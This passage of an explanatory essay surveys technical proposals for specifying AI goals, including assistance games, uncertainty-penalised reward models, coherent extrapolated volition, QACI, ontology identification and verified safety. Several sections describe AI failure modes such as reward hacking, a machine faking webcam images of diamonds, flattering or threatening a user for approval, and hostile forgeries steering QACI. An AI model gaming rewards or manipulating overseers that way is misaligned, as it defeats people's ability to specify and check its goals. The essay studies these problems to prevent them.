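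Planning for the worst case can make a robot avoid things that are harmless or even good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. A tidying robot built this way might refuse to cross a new rug. The method also can't work unless something close to the true objective is among the possibilities the robot considers. A robot that considers only weighted sums of a few measurements will miss any preference that doesn't have that form.

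### Asking Alice

The robot could ask Alice about the lava instead of avoiding it. If she says +2 or 0, it goes straight across and gets 3.2 or 1.2. If she says −2, it goes round and gets 0.8. The average is 1.73, compared with 1.2 at best without asking, so the question is worth up to 0.53, even to a robot that isn't cautious at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes the general point that a machine can average away uncertainty that nobody will ever resolve, but can't do so when more evidence may arrive.

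In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The person knows that the robot is learning and may choose actions specifically to teach it, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the person behaves as if nobody were watching.

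The robot's uncertainty also affects how it responds to an off switch. If Alice reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan is bad for her. Russell reports a result that a robot uncertain about her preferences never has a positive reason to stop her, and may have a reason to let her switch it off. A robot that is certain of its formula learns nothing from her reaching for the switch. The strength of the evidence depends on Alice's judgement, so the robot still needs to estimate how often she makes mistakes.

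*AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier studies of these games used small grids and around ten possible rewards or fewer, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. Picking out one of ten takes 3.3 bits, while picking out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ takes about 1,330 bits, or roughly 166 characters of plain text. That is a very large step for the method, but 1,330 bits is still tiny next to most of the estimates of what human goals might require.

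The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found remains. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a version of the game in which the robot doesn't know the person's tastes or the particular errors they make, but both sides know the statistical model from which those tastes and errors come. Somebody has to supply that model, and if it's wrong, the robot may learn the wrong preferences with great confidence. Russell lists other open questions, including what a robot should do when its actions affect several people who want different things, and how to stop it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

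### Reward models that can be unsure

Several groups have brought the same idea to language models. A common approach is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score where they disagree. Suppose three of them give a plain answer 3 points each, and give an answer that ends in a wedding party 6, 5 and −1. The wedding has the higher average, 3.33. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score

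$$\tilde r = -c \,\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/c}\right]$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards r. With c = 1, the plain answer still gets 3, but the wedding gets only 0.1. A very large c gives back the ordinary average, and a c close to zero gives the lowest of the three scores. Hahami and colleagues show that a third common rule, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement, is an approximation to the same formula.

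Researchers have tried many variants. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, notes that some methods penalise uncertain answers and others filter them out. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises rewards based on features for which the reward model has little evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) changes group relative policy optimisation, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, so that unreliable rewards count for less. It reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

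Singha (2026) makes the largest claim, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method discounts a reward when the machine's own estimates differ or when human judges disagree, and Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. The tests used small grids and simulated robots, with three simulated judges in place of people. Singha explicitly assumes that the more uncertain a reward is, the more wrong it can be.

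Discounting the reward when reward models disagree helps only if they disagree where they are wrong. That is plausible for answers unlike anything in the data. But if three reward models have all learned from the same comparisons to score apologies highly, they will agree about apologies, and the discount won't correct the error. Nor would it help with a robot hand that fools every judge in the same way.

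### A formula that nobody can read

Nobody has to write a learned formula by hand, and it may cover things its developers forgot. Reward models usually start from a language model, whose training text includes a great deal about cats. If a family trains a reward model by comparing videos of tidy rooms, the resulting formula might lower the score when a cat is frightened, even if nobody thought to list the cat.

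Nobody can read a learned formula. The largest proxy that Aouad and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters and takes up 8 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits per parameter, over 100 million times as much as the tidying formula. Anyone can see that the tidying formula has no term for the cat. But a developer can't look through 4 billion numbers to find out whether the reward model rewards apologies, and usually has to optimise against it and read the outputs.

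Repairs to a reward model are also less precise than repairs to a written formula. The designer of the tidying robot fixed the trick with the toy box by adding one term, and could work out what the change would do. To fix a reward model, the developer collects more comparisons and retrains it, which may change other scores. The retrained model is still a proxy with errors, so the optimiser needs the same restraints as with a written formula, such as early stopping or a quantilizer.

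## Can mathematics define good behaviour without listing it?

A designer can also define a goal by describing it without stating it outright. "The number of primes below a million" specifies exactly one number, and someone can write the phrase without knowing that the number is 78,498. Similarly, a formula might specify the conclusion people would reach if they thought about their values for long enough, and leave the machine to work it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Such a formula could be short even if human values are very complex, because it would refer to the people who hold those values instead of listing the values.

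### Fred and the two boxes

The earliest well-known proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is written in ordinary English. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but goes against what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*, since Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

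Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should begin by carrying out the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. He describes this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The third condition, being more like the people we wish we were, covers cases such as that of Fred, who plans to kill Steve. Fred believes he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He would be horrified by the plan if the hatred faded, so his extrapolated volition doesn't include the killing.

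The further the extrapolation goes, the less a person may recognise the result. Yudkowsky therefore tracks how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today, how unpredictable it is, and how much it contradicts itself. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, because agreement between people isn't decided by majority vote.

Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the machine should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

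None of this is mathematics yet. Yudkowsky calls the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "something complicated" and describes his measures as ad hoc. A programmer would still have to decide how long the imagined people think and how to weigh a strong feeling against a considered one.

### Centuries of thought in one definition

Eight years later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote down a precise version. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical blog post, summarises it in two steps. The first is to make a mathematical model of one human brain, and the second is to specify an environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The goal U is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the definition fixes U whether or not anyone knows what it is.

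The post compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but complicated to compute exactly. Some questions about that number are still easy to answer. By the prime number theorem, about one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ of the numbers below the limit is prime, and the resulting estimate of the total is off by about one part in 10³⁰. But nobody knows whether the total is odd or even. Questions about U probably vary as much in difficulty. A machine might be nearly certain that centuries of reflection wouldn't lead a person to favour poisoning the water supply, and have no idea how that person would weigh freedom against safety.

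In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano says that, to his knowledge, his definition was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. The tidying formula fails that test because it gave no weight to the cat. Christiano says his own definition still isn't an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

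A definition like this first has to pick out a person. One way is to take the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned against relying on shortness. If the universe has a short description, the best description of a person may consist mostly of the description of the universe, and so fail to isolate anything about the person. If somebody with far greater resources is simulating the person, the definition may pick out the simulator instead.

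### Go stones, coffee and diamonds

Winning at Go is easy to define with a formula. The board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, and the rules determine the winner from their state. "Bring me a coffee" is much harder, because the formula has to specify which arrangements of matter count as "coffee" and which count as "me". Those definitions must still apply when the machine learns to describe matter differently.

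*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, examines this question using a hypothetical machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The article also assumes the machine has unlimited computing power, so that the only problem left is stating the goal.

Designers couldn't give AIXI such a goal, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict sensor readings, and no general rule can identify what represents carbon in an arbitrary program. If they asked for pictures of diamonds instead, the machine could just make its webcam show them.

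Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the machine's hypotheses to universes of indivisible atoms, in which every carbon atom is an object of type 6. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, defined as the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of type 6. The machine then observes experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so the simplest one that fits is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the machine's webcam. The machine now tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer and ignores the carbon in ours.

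A chemist in the same position would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep making diamonds. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. Rebinding also involves choices, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, but designers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have made that choice. The LessWrong article compares this to asking how much a chimpanzee matters, once we know that chimpanzees have some of the parts that make up a human mind.

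The machine could ask its programmers, but if its goal system also defines them in the old terms, it may be unable to find them. The problem would probably also arise long before any new physics, since a machine could lose track of its goal just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Translating an old goal

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to translate a machine's goals automatically from an old model of the world to a new one. In his example, a machine models its world as a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

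De Blanc's method looks for translations between the new positions and the old ones, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as accurately as possible. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the two corridors, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position between the old second and third, at 50.3% and 49.6%. The goal therefore moved to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

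But if the original goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would make the new second position worth 1 and the middle one worth 0.503. The value of 0.503 comes from a rule for matching predictions, not from anyone's decision that the middle should be worth about half as much. The rule contains no information about why anyone wanted the machine to stand in the second position. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

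Another remedy, suggested in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to write a description of the desired objects that will match something in whatever model the machine learns. The paper accepts that this makes the goal more complicated, because nobody knows the model when writing the description. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong discusses how a machine might sensibly extend a concept such as mass when it learns about special relativity. Extending "mass" also involves a choice, since physicists can use the word for a quantity that grows with speed or for one that doesn't.

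Orthogonal, a small alignment research organisation, goes further and argues that a goal should be *fully formal*, with no human concept for the machine to interpret. A goal that refers to "people" inside the machine's own model may stop referring to them when the model changes, and a machine that keeps improving itself will change its model repeatedly. The number of primes below a million, by contrast, does not depend on what the machine believes about the physical world.

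### QACI step by step

A fully formal goal still has to connect with people. Orthogonal's main proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), does this through a computer file. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson set out the mathematics, and Leake explains it in a dialogue between anime characters.

Before anyone launches the AI, a user generates a random file of perhaps several gigabytes and looks at it. If it contained a question, the user would spend about a week on it and save an answer in a second file. The file contains random noise, so the user answers nothing, but the mathematics defines the answer the user would have saved if there had been a question.

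It begins with a program that runs every possible computation, on the assumption that our universe is one of them. Simple starting conditions get more weight than complicated ones, and each later step of the computation gets less weight than the one before. If the weight halved at every step, the thousandth step would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Leake and Persson instead make the weight inversely proportional to the square of the step number, which gives the thousandth step a weight of roughly a millionth.

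The next step is to *locate* the file, using pairs of programs. The first program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts them back together, possibly with a different file. Suppose the world were the eight bits 00101101 and the file were 1011. The first program could take out bits three to six, leaving 00 and 01. The second could then insert 0110 between them to give 00011001. A pair counts only if the first program can find the new file in the new world, which excludes a program that prints 1011 whatever it is given. Simple, fast pairs get more weight, as do pairs whose altered worlds share more of their past with the original.

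The file has to be large so that the programs don't find it in the wrong place. Four random bits have a one in sixteen chance of being 1011, but a one-gigabyte file has eight billion bits and almost never turns up by accident. Two more large files, one made before the question and one after it, help identify the right world and time. They might include a copy of Wikipedia.

After locating the file, the definition replaces the noise with a question, such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded to the same length. In that altered world, the user opens the file, finds the question and starts working on it.

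The definition then finds the answer by searching the altered world's future for a file with a special signature. Leake and Persson require a signature that people can compute but the AI can't. The search also takes the earliest match, to reduce the risk of finding a forgery made by a later AI.

Finally, the answer has to be a mathematical expression that gives a score to every action a the AI could take. Because there are many hypotheses h about the right world and the right files, the definition combines their answers. In simplified form,

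$$S(a) = \sum_h P(h)\,u_h(a)$$

where P(h) is the weight of a hypothesis and $u_h$ is the scoring function that the user would have written if it were true. The AI looks for an action with a high total score, outputs it and stops. The action might be a single computer command, and Leake expects that it would build and launch a better AI.

A week is a short time for moral philosophy, so the user can include another QACI question in the answer and pass notes to another imaginary week. Many weeks can also run in parallel, in case an accident stops the user in one of them. Leake regards the scheme as an implementation of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. It starts with one user instead of all humankind, though a thoughtful user could ask for a process that includes everyone else.

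QACI has a clear advantage over a reward that depends on a person's approval. The imagined week comes before the AI's launch, so the AI can't flatter or threaten the user into giving a convenient answer. Discoveries in physics would change which hypotheses the AI considers likely, but not the expression it is trying to maximise. But the approach depends entirely on finding the right file.

### Wrong files and assumed priors

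Leake distinguishes accidental mistakes from hostile ones. Suppose the right user would give a good action a score of 0.9 and a bad one 0.2. If 30% of the weight falls on random files that give both actions an average score of 0.5, the totals are 0.78 and 0.29, and the good action still scores higher. If that 30% instead falls on a hostile intelligence that gives the good action 0 and the bad one 1, the totals are 0.63 and 0.44. The bad action scores higher once the hostile intelligence's share passes 41%.

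The weights come from a prior that somebody has to choose. They depend on which programs count as simple, on the assumption that the universe is a computation, and on how quickly later steps lose weight. One of Leake's characters says of the last of these that "at some point you just have to pick something". The choice could affect the result, because an alien superintelligence in some simple universe might have a reason to produce copies of the user's file, and the weight of those copies would depend on the prior.

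The signatures, the extra files and the preference for early answers are meant to keep that share small. Leake and Persson also consider bargaining rules that would make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another. Leake lists the remaining danger as an open problem, along with the possibility that somebody launches a hostile AI during the imagined week. No one has calculated the share, so the argument that it is below 41%, or any other limit, rests on intuition.

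### Goals that nobody can compute

No computer could evaluate QACI's expression, which covers the histories of whole universes. Leake replies that people already make reasonable guesses about such questions. Even if someone defined a conversation as the result of running the universe forward from its beginning, a person who knew the speakers could guess what they were thinking about. An AI could ask people for help, so its guesses could be at least as good as theirs. June Ku, who defends a similar approach, also expects a practical AI to use heuristics and approximations, but thinks it still needs an accurate concept of what it is approximating.

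That answers the complaint that an uncomputable goal is useless, but it doesn't show that the guesses would be good enough for a strong optimiser, which tends to pick actions whose scores it has overestimated. A reader of Leake's dialogue also objected that the machine probably has to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme works at all, whereas a safer plan would start with a weak system and increase its power only as needed.

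### Getting the formula into a machine

Current training methods cannot use such a formula. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each attempt, and nobody can calculate one from QACI. A developer could paste the definition into a language model's prompt, but the model would interpret it like any other text, so the formula would become a written instruction. The model would follow it only as far as its earlier training had taught it to.

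Orthogonal accepts that today's systems don't pursue formal goals, and wants to design a new kind of AI that would. Leake argues that researchers should work on the goal and the machine separately, assuming in each case that the other is solved. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, but only the work on the goal is public, because Leake considers it dangerous to publish methods for building powerful goal-directed AI. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether anyone is close to building the machine.

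### Can anyone formalise morality?

Some people doubt that an equation should define good behaviour because they don't use equations to decide what is right. They wouldn't trust themselves to follow one blindly, so they see no reason to trust a machine that does.

Some researchers have tried to write a moral theory directly in mathematics. Oesterheld (2016) formalised preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences, in a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. He used Bayes' theorem to infer which utility function a pattern in the grid is likely to have. At least one moral theory can therefore be stated precisely in a simple world, though many people reject that theory.

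Indirect definitions avoid most of this objection because they don't contain a moral theory. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good its author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The mathematics has to specify the person and the process, but the person can still judge by intuition. The choice of process then matters morally. Two careful people might reach different conclusions after centuries alone, and one person might conclude something different alone than in company. Yudkowsky included "grown up farther together" for this reason, but the designer still has to choose who is included.

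### Proving that a machine stays within limits

A narrower programme uses mathematics only to define what a machine must not do. A rule that two aircraft must stay 150 metres apart is much easier to write than a formula for where people should fly and why. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that model.

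The best-known specifications that software has been proved to meet are narrow. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. One property is that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2009, the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 operating-system kernel were proved to meet their specification. The original proof assumed that the hardware and compiler worked correctly. As of 2026, no comparable specification of "harms nobody" exists for an AI assistant that deals with the public.

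Critics object that a proof covers only the model and the property that somebody wrote down. For example, under the law u = −0.618x, the model of the cart on its rail gets closer to the mark every second, so it is easy to prove that the cart never moves further from the mark than where it started. But if the real cart's motor is four times as strong as the model assumes, the cart overshoots by more each time, and the proof, though correct, does not apply to it.

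An engineer can make the model less specific and prove the property for a range of motors. With a motor k times as strong as expected, each second multiplies the cart's distance from the mark by 1 − 0.618k, so the cart never moves further away for any k up to about 3.2. Someone can measure the motor to check whether the proof applies. The proof still doesn't cover a child sitting on the rail five metres from the mark, because neither the model nor the property includes a child.
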